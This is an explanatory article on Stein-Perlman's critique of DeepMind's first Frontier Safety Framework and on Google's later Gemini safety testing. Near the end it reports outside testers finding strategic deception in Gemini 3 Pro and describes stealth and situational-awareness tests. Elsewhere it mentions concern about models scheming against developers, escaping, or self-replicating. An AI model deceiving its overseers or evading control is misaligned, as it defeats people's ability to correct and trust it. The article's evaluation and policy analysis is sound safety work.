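# Zach Stein-Perlman's critique of Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework

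## What the first Frontier Safety Framework said

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks from its most capable AI models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released version 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times since. The seven-page first version described the capabilities that would worry the company in a future model, the tests it planned to run for them, and the safeguards it might apply if a model came close to having them.

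Zach Stein-Perlman responded to the framework within a day. He ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the leading AI developers on what they were doing about safety. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me"; he has since left it and now researches donation opportunities. His main objection, in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), was that the company had promised nothing.

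### Responsible scaling policies

The expectations came largely from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined a responsible scaling policy as a developer's statement of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or improving its models until those protections improve.

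METR illustrated this with biological weapons. If a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through making one, its developer would need restrictions reliable enough that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help. The developer would also need security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief could get around the restrictions. If the developer lacked those restrictions, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If its security fell short, it should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more such models until its security improved.

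METR said a good policy has five components: limits (which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under "response", METR asked whether the developer was prepared to pause. It also allowed for an exception in which a developer might, in some scenarios, continue scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors' continued scaling to be unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, such as pressing for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR presented voluntary policies as a first step that companies could take without waiting for governments, and did not expect them to be enough.

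Two companies had such policies before DeepMind did. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI would rate each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to score "medium" or lower to be deployed and "high" or lower to be developed further.

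DeepMind cited all three documents in a footnote. It placed its own framework under the heading "Responsible Capability Scaling", a term the British government had promoted for such policies. Anthropic had welcomed the term in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

### Seven thresholds in four domains

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), points at which a model may pose a heightened risk without added safeguards. To identify them, DeepMind looked at the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a given domain and asked what minimal set of capabilities the model would need.

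| Domain | CCL | The model could… |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | acquire resources by itself and use them to run further copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | significantly help an expert develop novel biological threats that could cause a high-severity incident |
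| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, for instance on critical national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
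| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

These describe what a model could bring about in the world. DeepMind had not yet translated any of them into a test score, and the only figure among them is the tripled pace of progress. Nearly all the reasoning behind them concerns misuse. Even for autonomy, DeepMind defined the risk as the misuse of models that can act independently over long periods, rather than as a model escaping control. For machine learning R&D, it was concerned that a model that speeds up AI research could put cutting-edge systems into the hands of malicious actors.

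In a footnote, DeepMind defined a model's capabilities broadly, to include those that "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding would add. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Under this definition, a model could reach a CCL before anyone had built the product that made it dangerous.

### Testing, and the safety buffer

DeepMind planned to use "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching a CCL. Each test has a set pass mark, and a pass means the model might reach the CCL before the next round of testing. DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute measures a model's scale by combining computing power, model size, amount of data and algorithmic improvements. DeepMind roughly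 estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

A model keeps improving between tests, so the warning has to come early. DeepMind wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. For example, if a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute, it should pass the warning test by 10 units.

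The worst case shows the reason for the factor of six. If DeepMind tests a model at 9.9 units and it does not pass, the next test comes at six times that, 59.4 units. The model passes there, which gives a warning just before the CCL at 60. If models passed the test only from 20 units upwards, a model could trigger no warning at 15 units and not be tested again until 90, well beyond the CCL.

On paper, then, the buffer is just large enough. In the worst case, the warning comes when the model's effective compute is 1 per cent below the threshold, which leaves little time to build safeguards. Anthropic had chosen the same sixfold buffer but a shorter testing interval, every fourfold increase, so that training could safely continue during the tests. In the same example, a model that narrowly missed triggering the warning at 9.9 units would next be tested at 39.6, and its effective compute could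 grow by another half before it reached 60. OpenAI's interval was shorter still, at every increase of more than twofold.

The arithmetic also works only if tests can recognise a model that is a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a capability no model has yet shown. DeepMind had not finished designing those tests. In the company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) pointed to dangerous-capability tests that its safety team had already tried on its best models, and to research on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. They said this work could grow into an early warning system.

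### What would follow a warning

When a model passed the warning tests, DeepMind would "formulate a response plan" based on its analysis of the CCL, the test results, any further risks found in the review and the model's intended setting. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan would consider the overall balance of benefits and risks, and cautioned that safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities.

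For these plans the framework supplies two menus. The first consists of security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft, at five levels:

- Level 0 is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication.
- Level 1 limits access to the weights of the most valuable models.
- Level 2 stops people outside the core research team from reaching the weights on their own authority, with exceptions for business need.
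- Level 3 admits developers only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs.
- Level 4 puts the weights largely out of human reach, on specialised hardware.

DeepMind roughly matched its levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 to levels 3, 3–4, 4 and 5 respectively on a scale from the research institute RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published the final version of that scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* two weeks after the FSF came out; DeepMind had used their 2023 interim report. The RAND levels describe how capable an attacker the defences can withstand. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, summarised level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a developer that is a nation state's priority target.

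The framework describes four levels of deployment mitigations, which are meant to stop people from using a deployed model's dangerous capabilities. Level 0 is general safety training and filtering. At level 1, DeepMind would aim the usual industry safeguards at the specific capability and periodically have testers try to break them. Level 2 requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low. DeepMind would use it to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be, and would release the model only after showing that they met the target. Level 2 also includes some monitoring of large-scale use inside the company. Level 3 would give high confidence that nobody can access the capability, and DeepMind acknowledged that achieving this was an open research problem.

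Stein-Perlman pointed out that the numbering is easy to misread. The CCL and mitigation levels are independent scales, and version 1.0 contains no table that connects them, so a "level 1" CCL does not call for "level 1" mitigations.

Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning-test thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise warning test for the Critical Capability Level (CCL) in question. The purpose was "to ensure models will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations", and to ensure that no model with a critical capability would be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations.

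The sentence lets DeepMind either stop work on the model or continue under additional protocols, and a better test would count as one. There is a reasonable case for allowing this choice. Designers set a warning test to go off early, so a model that sets it off may still be far from the CCL, and a more precise test could show that. Anthropic allowed for the same possibility but required training to stop while it analysed the result. Training could resume only once the company had either shown that the test was too cautious and written new ones, or put the required safeguards in place. DeepMind did not specify an order of steps or limit how long work could continue under the additional protocols.

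The stated purpose does restrain both routes. Read strictly, it excludes any model that reaches a CCL without appropriate security, however DeepMind got there. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), accordingly listed the passage among the three companies' conditions for halting development and deployment, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording was much firmer. But the strength of the restraint depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate", and DeepMind had not yet decided which level of safeguards was appropriate for each CCL.

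DeepMind left that decision, and much else, to a future version. It wrote that it would develop plans mapping the CCLs to the security and deployment levels as it understood the risks better. It named misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human interests of their own accord, as a possible addition that might need new tests and controls. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks were also possible additions, and the company was already testing models for them outside the framework. It was "exploring" whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model passed a warning test, and how to involve independent third parties in its assessments. It aimed to implement the initial framework by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks arrived.

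### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after the framework's publication, Google signed the stronger Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the opening of an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including "Google / Google DeepMind", Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

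The full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In paragraph II, the companies agree to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, so a CCL could serve as one, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Under paragraph IV, once a model crosses a threshold, companies are to develop and deploy it further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations can keep the risk below it. Later paragraphs call for companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry this out and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play.

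The pledge in paragraph IV has no second route like the one DeepMind kept open in its own framework. But the pledge is voluntary, and the companies themselves set the thresholds and judge whether a model stays below them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly.

METR and Stein-Perlman differed on how far DeepMind's existing document already met these terms. In August 2024 METR, which was cataloguing the themes that the policies shared, counted it as one of three published policies that contained the elements in paragraphs I to IV. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, had gone through the same paragraphs on the day of the announcement, by his own account off the top of his head. He looked at what each company had bound itself to do and was less generous. On paragraph IV, he wrote that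 Anthropic had committed to have specified safeguards in place or pause, and that OpenAI had committed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, as a last resort, pause. Google, he wrote, "commits to make a plan".

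## Stein-Perlman's case against the framework

Stein-Perlman criticised the framework on 17 May, the day DeepMind released it and before the summit. In a short notice, he doubted that it deserved the name "responsible scaling policy". He wrote that it contained no commitments, that it hardly discussed which safety practices would follow from which test results, and that its deployment safeguards were vague and dealt only with misuse. He expanded on these complaints in a post the next day and added notes on particular passages.

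### Plans and promises

Stein-Perlman observed that DeepMind used the word "aim" a lot and never used the word "commit". He was right. Some form of "aim" appears seven times in version 1.0, and "commit" does not appear. But only one of the seven uses concerns something DeepMind would do to a model, which is to test it at every sixfold increase in effective compute. The others describe the framework's purpose, its timetable, the contents of future versions and the goal of one class of safeguards.

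Elsewhere Google DeepMind used firmer verbs, saying it "will formulate a response plan" when a model passes the warning tests and "will apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds". These are promises in ordinary English, so asking whether an outsider could tell if DeepMind had broken them is more useful than counting words.

An outsider could not check whether DeepMind had kept its promise to make a response plan, because DeepMind had not published the tests or their pass marks, so nobody else would know when a plan was due. DeepMind set no deadline or minimum contents for the plan and did not commit to showing it to anyone. It could meet the requirement by deciding to carry on as before with one extra filter. Three days later, in his comments on the Seoul commitments, Stein-Perlman counted the response plan as a commitment. It requires almost nothing of DeepMind,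 but it makes his flat statement that the framework contains no commitments slightly too strong.

Ideally, Stein-Perlman wrote, companies would make hard commitments, also say what they expect to do, and clearly distinguish the two. He found DeepMind's account of its plans helpful, but thought that without commitments the company "shouldn't get much credit". The post does not explain why, but the distinction matters most when a safeguard becomes burdensome. If a rival is about to release a stronger model, a developer that has only announced a plan can drop it without breaking its word, while one that has made a commitment must keep it, break it or publicly revise it.

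OpenAI's release of GPT-4o that month shows both the value and the limits of promises. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had released the model without the risk scorecard it had committed to publishing. DeepMind had made no such promise, yet it had published the results of dangerous-capability tests on its recent models, so it had disclosed more on this point despite its weaker policy. But critics could call OpenAI's omission a breach only because it had promised the scorecard, which it did publish later.

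### No safeguard tied to a test result

Stein-Perlman argued that the framework was too imprecise for anyone to commit to, so firmer wording alone would not have satisfied him. DeepMind could promise to run its tests regularly, but it had not said which safeguards it would apply for which results.

Suppose DeepMind had committed to following all of version 1.0, and a model then passed the warning test for helping amateurs make biological weapons. The company would have five security levels and four deployment levels to choose from, or twenty pairings. DeepMind ruled out a few of these, since its level 2 deployment mitigations include level 2 security. Its only guidance for choosing among the rest was that the safeguards should be "appropriate".

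In a footnote, Stein-Perlman acknowledged that DeepMind planned to map the CCLs to levels of safeguards. He worried that it might do so only after a model had set off a warning, since DeepMind would write its response plan then. DeepMind had listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance" as a core component of responsible capability scaling. A plan written after the warning but before the model reached the CCL would still fit that description, but DeepMind would already have the model and, in the worst case under its testing schedule, very little time to write the plan.

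Stein-Perlman preferred Anthropic's policy, though it was not much more detailed than DeepMind's. He credited Anthropic with promising to have safeguards in place before its models reached "ASL-3", the safety level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but added that those safeguards "aren't concrete or great". Still, Anthropic had attached some safeguards to a threshold in advance, which DeepMind had not done for any of its seven thresholds.

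### Internal use and outside checks

Stein-Perlman also complained that DeepMind did not say whether "deployment" included internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work. He thought much of the risk might come from laboratories using their models to develop AI. In the comments on his post, he said he was more worried about a model scheming against its developers and escaping than about employees misusing it. Two of the seven CCLs concern AI research. If "deployment" means only release to customers, DeepMind could let its own staff use a model that automates AI research without triggering the requirement for deployment mitigations.

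Version 1.0's deployment mitigations include some monitoring of internal use at level 2 and tight restrictions on it at level 3, but Google DeepMind did not connect either level to the CCLs for AI research. A participant in the discussion reported having sent a senior DeepMind employee some advice on such policies two weeks earlier, with the ambiguity over whether "deployment" included internal use at the top of the list. DeepMind replied to the post that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated.

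He also found no mention of testing deployed models, whose abilities can grow as people find better prompts and build tools around them. DeepMind later told him that its three-month testing interval covered this, though readers were unlikely to infer that from the phrase "fine-tuning progress".

His complaint about accountability is fully justified. DeepMind promised no outside testing, no publication of results and no announcement when a model reached a threshold. The company would write and run the tests, set the pass marks and choose the response. Outsiders who did not know about a warning could not ask what DeepMind had done about it. Google had given the British government's AI Safety Institute access to its Gemini model before release, but Stein-Perlman considered this access minimal because Google shared only a version trained to be harmless, with its safety filters on. To find out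 how a model could be misused, testers need access to it without those protections.

DeepMind also did not say how it would amend the framework, beyond reviewing it periodically and publishing "substantive revisions as appropriate". Anthropic had committed to publishing changes before they took effect. Without such a rule, a company can relax a threshold as a model approaches it and tell the public later. Stein-Perlman did not press the point because he thought the framework contained no formal commitments that could be amended.

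### Security

DeepMind's security levels mostly concern which employees can access a model's weights. Stein-Perlman called this disappointing because much else matters for security, but he was glad that DeepMind had matched its levels to RAND's more exhaustive ones. It is fair to say "mostly", since DeepMind's levels also include hardened software, reliable records of where a model came from and, at the top, dedicated hardware.

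He also objected that some people could still access the weights on their own authority at every level except the highest. This is correct, and it means that bribing one researcher could be enough to steal the weights. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had said it was introducing two-party control, under which nobody can access the weights alone, although Stein-Perlman noted that it had not announced that it had succeeded. He thought stopping people with access from sending the weights out was more important than reducing the number of people with access.

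The label "Status quo" on level 0 surprised Stein-Perlman most. Given Google's reputation for security, he had assumed that the company was already at about level 2 or 3 on its own scale, and he took the label to mean that it was at level 0. That reading is natural, but Google DeepMind described level 0 as industry-standard controls and did not state which level its own models had reached. If his reading was right, the protection of its best models fell short of even level 1, roughly the standard for withstanding cybercrime syndicates.

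A month later, Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed the document in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* and agreed that it was weak and unambitious. He found it "utterly bonkers" to protect a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro, then DeepMind's latest, only at level 0. He would have accepted level 2 for the time being, with preparations to move higher.

### Deployment safeguards and thresholds

Stein-Perlman did not object to aiming the deployment mitigations at misuse, but he said there were "basically no details". This is a fair description of level 1, where DeepMind would apply whatever safeguards prevailed in the industry, so its own standard could fall if its competitors' did. Level 2 is more detailed, with a safety case and a robustness target, but DeepMind gave no number for the target, did not say who would judge the safety case, and called all the options "illustrative".

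Stein-Perlman thought the capability thresholds were high. He wrote that six of the seven CCLs would be a "Really Big Deal" even in everyday terms, and that about four, which he did not name, would be a big deal for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exception among the seven is probably the automation of attacks on poorly defended organisations, since DeepMind noted that people with limited expertise could already carry these out. Mowshowitz reacted similarly, calling autonomy level 1 "a five alarm fire" and equating it with the level of risk at which OpenAI would stop training.

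Even so, Stein-Perlman declined to call the thresholds too high, because that depends on the safeguards that go with them. A high threshold might be acceptable if strong safeguards took effect well before a model reached it, but would be dangerous if the developer did nothing until then. One commenter feared that DeepMind might add little protection below these thresholds, because it had labelled the capabilities "level 1". The commenter guessed that existing defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, were already too weak for a model slightly below the biological thresholds. DeepMind's warning tests partly address this worry, since they should prompt a response before a model reaches a CCL, but DeepMind had not specified how strong that response would be.

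### Pausing

Stein-Perlman's post does not criticize DeepMind for failing to set real conditions for pausing, because it does not discuss pausing. His summary of the framework ends with the response plan and the levels of mitigations, and he never mentions DeepMind's sentence about putting work on hold or implementing additional protocols.

This is a gap in his argument. He wrote that there were "no advance commitments about safety practices", but DeepMind's sentence is the closest it came to making one. Mowshowitz read the sentence as a promise to halt development and deployment until the safeguards were in place, which is too generous given the second option.

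Several of Stein-Perlman's other arguments would apply to the sentence, although this is an inference he did not draw himself. His complaint that no safeguard is tied to a test result applies to the word "appropriate", which is undefined, so outsiders could not easily tell whether DeepMind had broken its commitment. A hold on deployment alone would not stop the company from using the model internally. And if DeepMind did not announce that a model had reached a threshold, nobody outside the company would know that the question of a hold had arisen.

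In his Seoul comments, Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic and OpenAI credit for their pause commitments, but in early 2025 he wrote that a responsible developer should not pause unilaterally. His criticism of DeepMind does not mean that he wanted it to promise to stop alone.

### What he praised, and his guess about the timing

Stein-Perlman thought that DeepMind had chosen good risk categories and that its CCLs, though short on detail, captured the right dimensions of risk within each. The testing plans seemed reasonable to him. This did not surprise him, because DeepMind had published a good paper on dangerous-capability tests two months earlier. He was pleased that the company itself, and not only its safety team, was discussing such tests.

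Mowshowitz was less satisfied on both counts. He thought persuasion was an obvious omission, since DeepMind had already tested Gemini 1.5 for it, and he considered sixfold gaps between tests "at best pushing it". Longer gaps make a developer rely more on the assumption that capabilities grow smoothly with scale. A commenter on his review replied that AI research, autonomy and cyberattacks were much more likely routes to extreme harm than persuasion.

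Stein-Perlman guessed that DeepMind had rushed the document out before the Seoul summit. He had heard that the safety team had better and more detailed plans, and hoped that these only needed polishing and would not have to be weakened to avoid a veto from DeepMind's leaders. The timing fits his guess. On the eve of the summit, Lue (2024) wrote for DeepMind in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* that the company had introduced the framework to contribute to discussions about managing risk. This shows that DeepMind had the summit in mind, but it doesn't show that the company cut the work short. The acknowledgements credit eight developers and seven leaders, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so senior people put their names to the published version, but this doesn't show whether a fuller draft existed.

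### How the other companies compared

Stein-Perlman ended the post with a short comparison of other developers. He said he was very comfortable with these judgements, but he did not justify them in detail and acknowledged that others disagreed.

- He called Anthropic's policy promising, but it lacked the "all-important" tests and safety practices for ASL-4, the next level up.
- He called OpenAI's framework unpromising. Its thresholds were far too high, it did not cover internal deployment, and OpenAI might have to share models with Microsoft despite its commitments.
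- Meta had nothing like a responsible scaling policy. It had begun testing for some dangerous capabilities with its Llama 3 models, but had made no commitments based on the results.
- Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set thresholds that would trigger a review by a joint safety board, but it had not published the thresholds or described any past review.

One commenter thought this was too kind to Anthropic and too hard on OpenAI. The commenter argued that OpenAI had at least proposed rules for the most dangerous models, whereas Anthropic had avoided criticism of its ASL-4 rules by not writing any. Calling Anthropic's policy promising and OpenAI's unpromising might reward Anthropic for leaving out the hardest part. The commenter agreed that OpenAI's thresholds were too high, but had come away with a clearer idea of how OpenAI planned to handle risks. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*,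 an essay from January 2024, had made a similar point, predicting that policymakers given an hour with each document would summarise OpenAI's concrete points better than Anthropic's.

"We just disagree," Stein-Perlman answered. He considered Anthropic's ASL-3 rules reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds and commitments unreasonable, and he gave weight to Anthropic's treating internal deployment like external deployment. He conceded that Anthropic's policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's if its ASL-4 rules proved meaningless. He also agreed that it was fair to describe Anthropic's policy, as the commenter had more bluntly, as an initial policy with few hard commitments and a focus on misuse. He added that Anthropic's openness about the missing part was very relevant to predicting its next version but much less relevant to judging its current commitments. The same reasoning applies to DeepMind,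 which had also listed its gaps. Its plans for future work were grounds for hope about version 2.0 but little reason to rate version 1.0 more highly.

Mowshowitz also criticized OpenAI's text less harshly. He thought it would be "pretty good" if the company followed its spirit, but he doubted that it would, citing promises OpenAI had already broken.

Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025) later ranked DeepMind above OpenAI, using much broader criteria than written policies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27 per cent, DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17, Meta 5 and Microsoft 3. A year later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, had given Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and DeepMind a C each. The institute's reviewers also found that these three companies and Meta had weakened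 or dropped earlier commitments to pause, including the kind of promise for which Stein-Perlman had given Anthropic and OpenAI credit in 2024.

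## DeepMind's reply and its conduct since

A senior DeepMind employee replied to Stein-Perlman in the comments under his post. Another commenter called the employee Rohin, so this was evidently Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of advanced AI at the company. Shah thanked Stein-Perlman for reading the document closely, corrected him on several points and defended DeepMind's decision to publish a framework without promises.

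### The case for trying before promising

Shah wrote that DeepMind preferred to try the framework for a while and fix its problems, because the science was young and best practice would have to change. He pointed out that the company was already running the tests without having committed to them. Its technical report on Gemini 1.5, for example, has a section of dangerous-capability results. He was also happy that the leaders of DeepMind and Google took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make, citing the FSF and Google's earlier voluntary commitments to the White House as examples.

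The science is young, which is a good reason not to fix some details. If DeepMind had committed to a particular pass mark in May 2024, it might later have had to choose between keeping a bad test and breaking its word. But this is a weaker reason to promise nothing. Even without mature science, a company can promise to publish its test results on the day it releases a model, or to tell a government when a model passes a warning test. Anthropic had already shown that a company can commit to rules and keep the right to change them.

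Shah's point about careful leaders is harder to judge from a document. A company that makes few promises because it means to keep them deserves more trust than one that makes many and breaks them, but outsiders can only tell which kind a company is by watching whether it keeps the promises it makes.

### The corrections

Stein-Perlman updated his post with two of Shah's corrections: the three-month testing interval covered models already in service, and "deployment" meant external release. Shah admitted that the framework's wording of the first point was poor. He added that DeepMind would also have to think about internal use for the AI research CCLs. Stein-Perlman hoped it would do so and make "appropriate commitments". Shah also agreed that the safeguards addressed only misuse, and said DeepMind had started there because misuse seemed likely to appear first.

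The two corrections on security had less effect. Shah doubted that Anthropic's two-party control would stop everyone from accessing the weights alone, since a developer that rents cloud computers still has to trust the cloud provider. Stein-Perlman replied that he was "pretty ignorant" about this and did not change his criticism. Shah also said that DeepMind had left many of RAND's measures out of its levels because Google already took them. He named two, both from RAND's level 3: a programme against insider threats and advanced red-teaming, in which a company has people attack its own systems.

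Stein-Perlman did not address this last point, though it is relevant to his alarm at the "Status quo" label. Google could be at level 0 for access to the weights and still have some strong defences elsewhere. But two measures are not enough to meet RAND's level 3, and Shah said he did not personally know the details.

Mowshowitz, whose review appeared a month later, agreed with Stein-Perlman's verdict but gave DeepMind more credit for publishing. He thought even a highly incomplete framework was far better than none, because outsiders can criticise and improve a published plan. He also noted that DeepMind's framework applied to all of Google, while OpenAI's did not bind Microsoft.

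He did not think firm wording was enough, either. He argued, with OpenAI in mind, that a framework is worth nothing if the company ignores it, and not worth much if the company follows it to the letter but not in spirit. By that standard, what DeepMind did after an inconvenient test result would matter more than whether it had used the word "commit". But after reading the text, Mowshowitz said he didn't know what DeepMind would do at each CCL.

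### Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind met its early-2025 target for implementing the framework. On 4 February Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

Seven weeks later, on 25 March, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published nothing about safety testing that day. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card (a summary of a model's design and test results) because Google considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing. A spokesperson had told the magazine a week earlier that Google had tested the model before release and the documents were "forthcoming".

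The card came out later that month, and an expert on AI governance called it meagre. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that this could leave specialised versions without published results, even though fine-tuning a model for coding or cybersecurity can markedly change its behaviour. More than six weeks after the public began using the model, the 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still described the detailed technical report as due after the 2.5 series became generally available.

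If the spokesperson was right that Google had done the testing, that supports Shah's claim that it would test without promising to. But people outside the company had no results to examine while the model was new and in wide use, and calling the release experimental did not change what they could do with the model.

The episode is also awkward for Shah's claim about taking commitments seriously. The FSF did not require Google to publish anything, so Google did not break it. Fortune could report an apparent violation only because Google had promised transparency to the American government and then at Seoul. Shah had cited the White House commitments, among others, as evidence of care. Google could argue that its promises did not cover experimental releases, but critics could point to written commitments, as they had with OpenAI's missing scorecard.

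### Which models set off a warning

Google documented the next generation of its models faster. The Gemini 3 Pro card in Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. The company also published a separate report on its framework tests that month.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also gives results for the earlier models. In these documents, an "alert threshold" is the pass mark of an early warning test. "Uplift" is the help a model gives an attacker, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

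| Model | Alert thresholds reached | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber uplift | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber uplift and CBRN uplift | Cyber CCL not reached; CBRN CCL at first not ruled out, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber uplift | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber uplift | CCL not reached |

The last row comes from the February 2026 model card, as summarised by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms and policies.

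Google released all four models. It treated an alert as a reason to look more closely and keep safeguards in place, not as a reason to stop. Gemini 3 Pro's cyber result is an example. Google tests cyber skills with 50 challenges that it built with an outside firm, 12 of them hard. The model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each, and a single success counts as solving it. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of these by unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

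That put the model above the alert threshold. Google then tested whether it had reached the CCL itself, using 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, from scouting a network to breaking into several machines in turn. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Version 1.0 had allowed for this response by listing a more precise test among the "additional protocols" that could replace a hold.

The choice was reasonable here because once a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on easy cyber tasks than on hard ones. Still, Google called the results on the new challenges preliminary and put off publishing the details, and its own experts interpreted the results.

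When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL. Its policy in such cases is to treat the model as possibly being at the CCL and "mitigate accordingly". It released Deep Think in August 2025 and later concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

In September Google revised the framework, and in November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold. It described the revised framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Deep Think, an older model, had reached the threshold before Google changed how it measured the danger. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a relevant biology benchmark, which tests planning DNA cloning experiments.

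Version 1.0 had no rule on amendments that would have prevented this. But Google's evidence for the new result was fairly broad. Experts in all four fields tried to extract dangerous help from the model. They found that it mostly saved time compared with searching the web and did not give the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It disclosed the change in method and kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

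Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds in the other misuse and research domains. It scored about twice as high as its predecessors on two AI research tasks, but its overall score on the full set of tasks was still well below the alert threshold. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than printed arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

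Google also published unfavorable findings about the model. Outside testers reported a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting unnoticed. It had passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven tests of whether it understood its own situation. In May 2024 DeepMind had only been exploring how to involve outsiders. Eighteen months later it was reporting their findings, though it summarized them itself and much of the testing used a slightly earlier version of the model.

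According to Google, none of the four models in the table reached a CCL. The record up to that point shows that the company would keep testing and add safeguards without having promised to, but not whether it would hold back a valuable model whose safeguards were not ready.

### Gemini 4

Google gave its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, Axios reported (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on the model on 13 October, and the model card bears the same date. The public documentation therefore came about two weeks after the first outside access.

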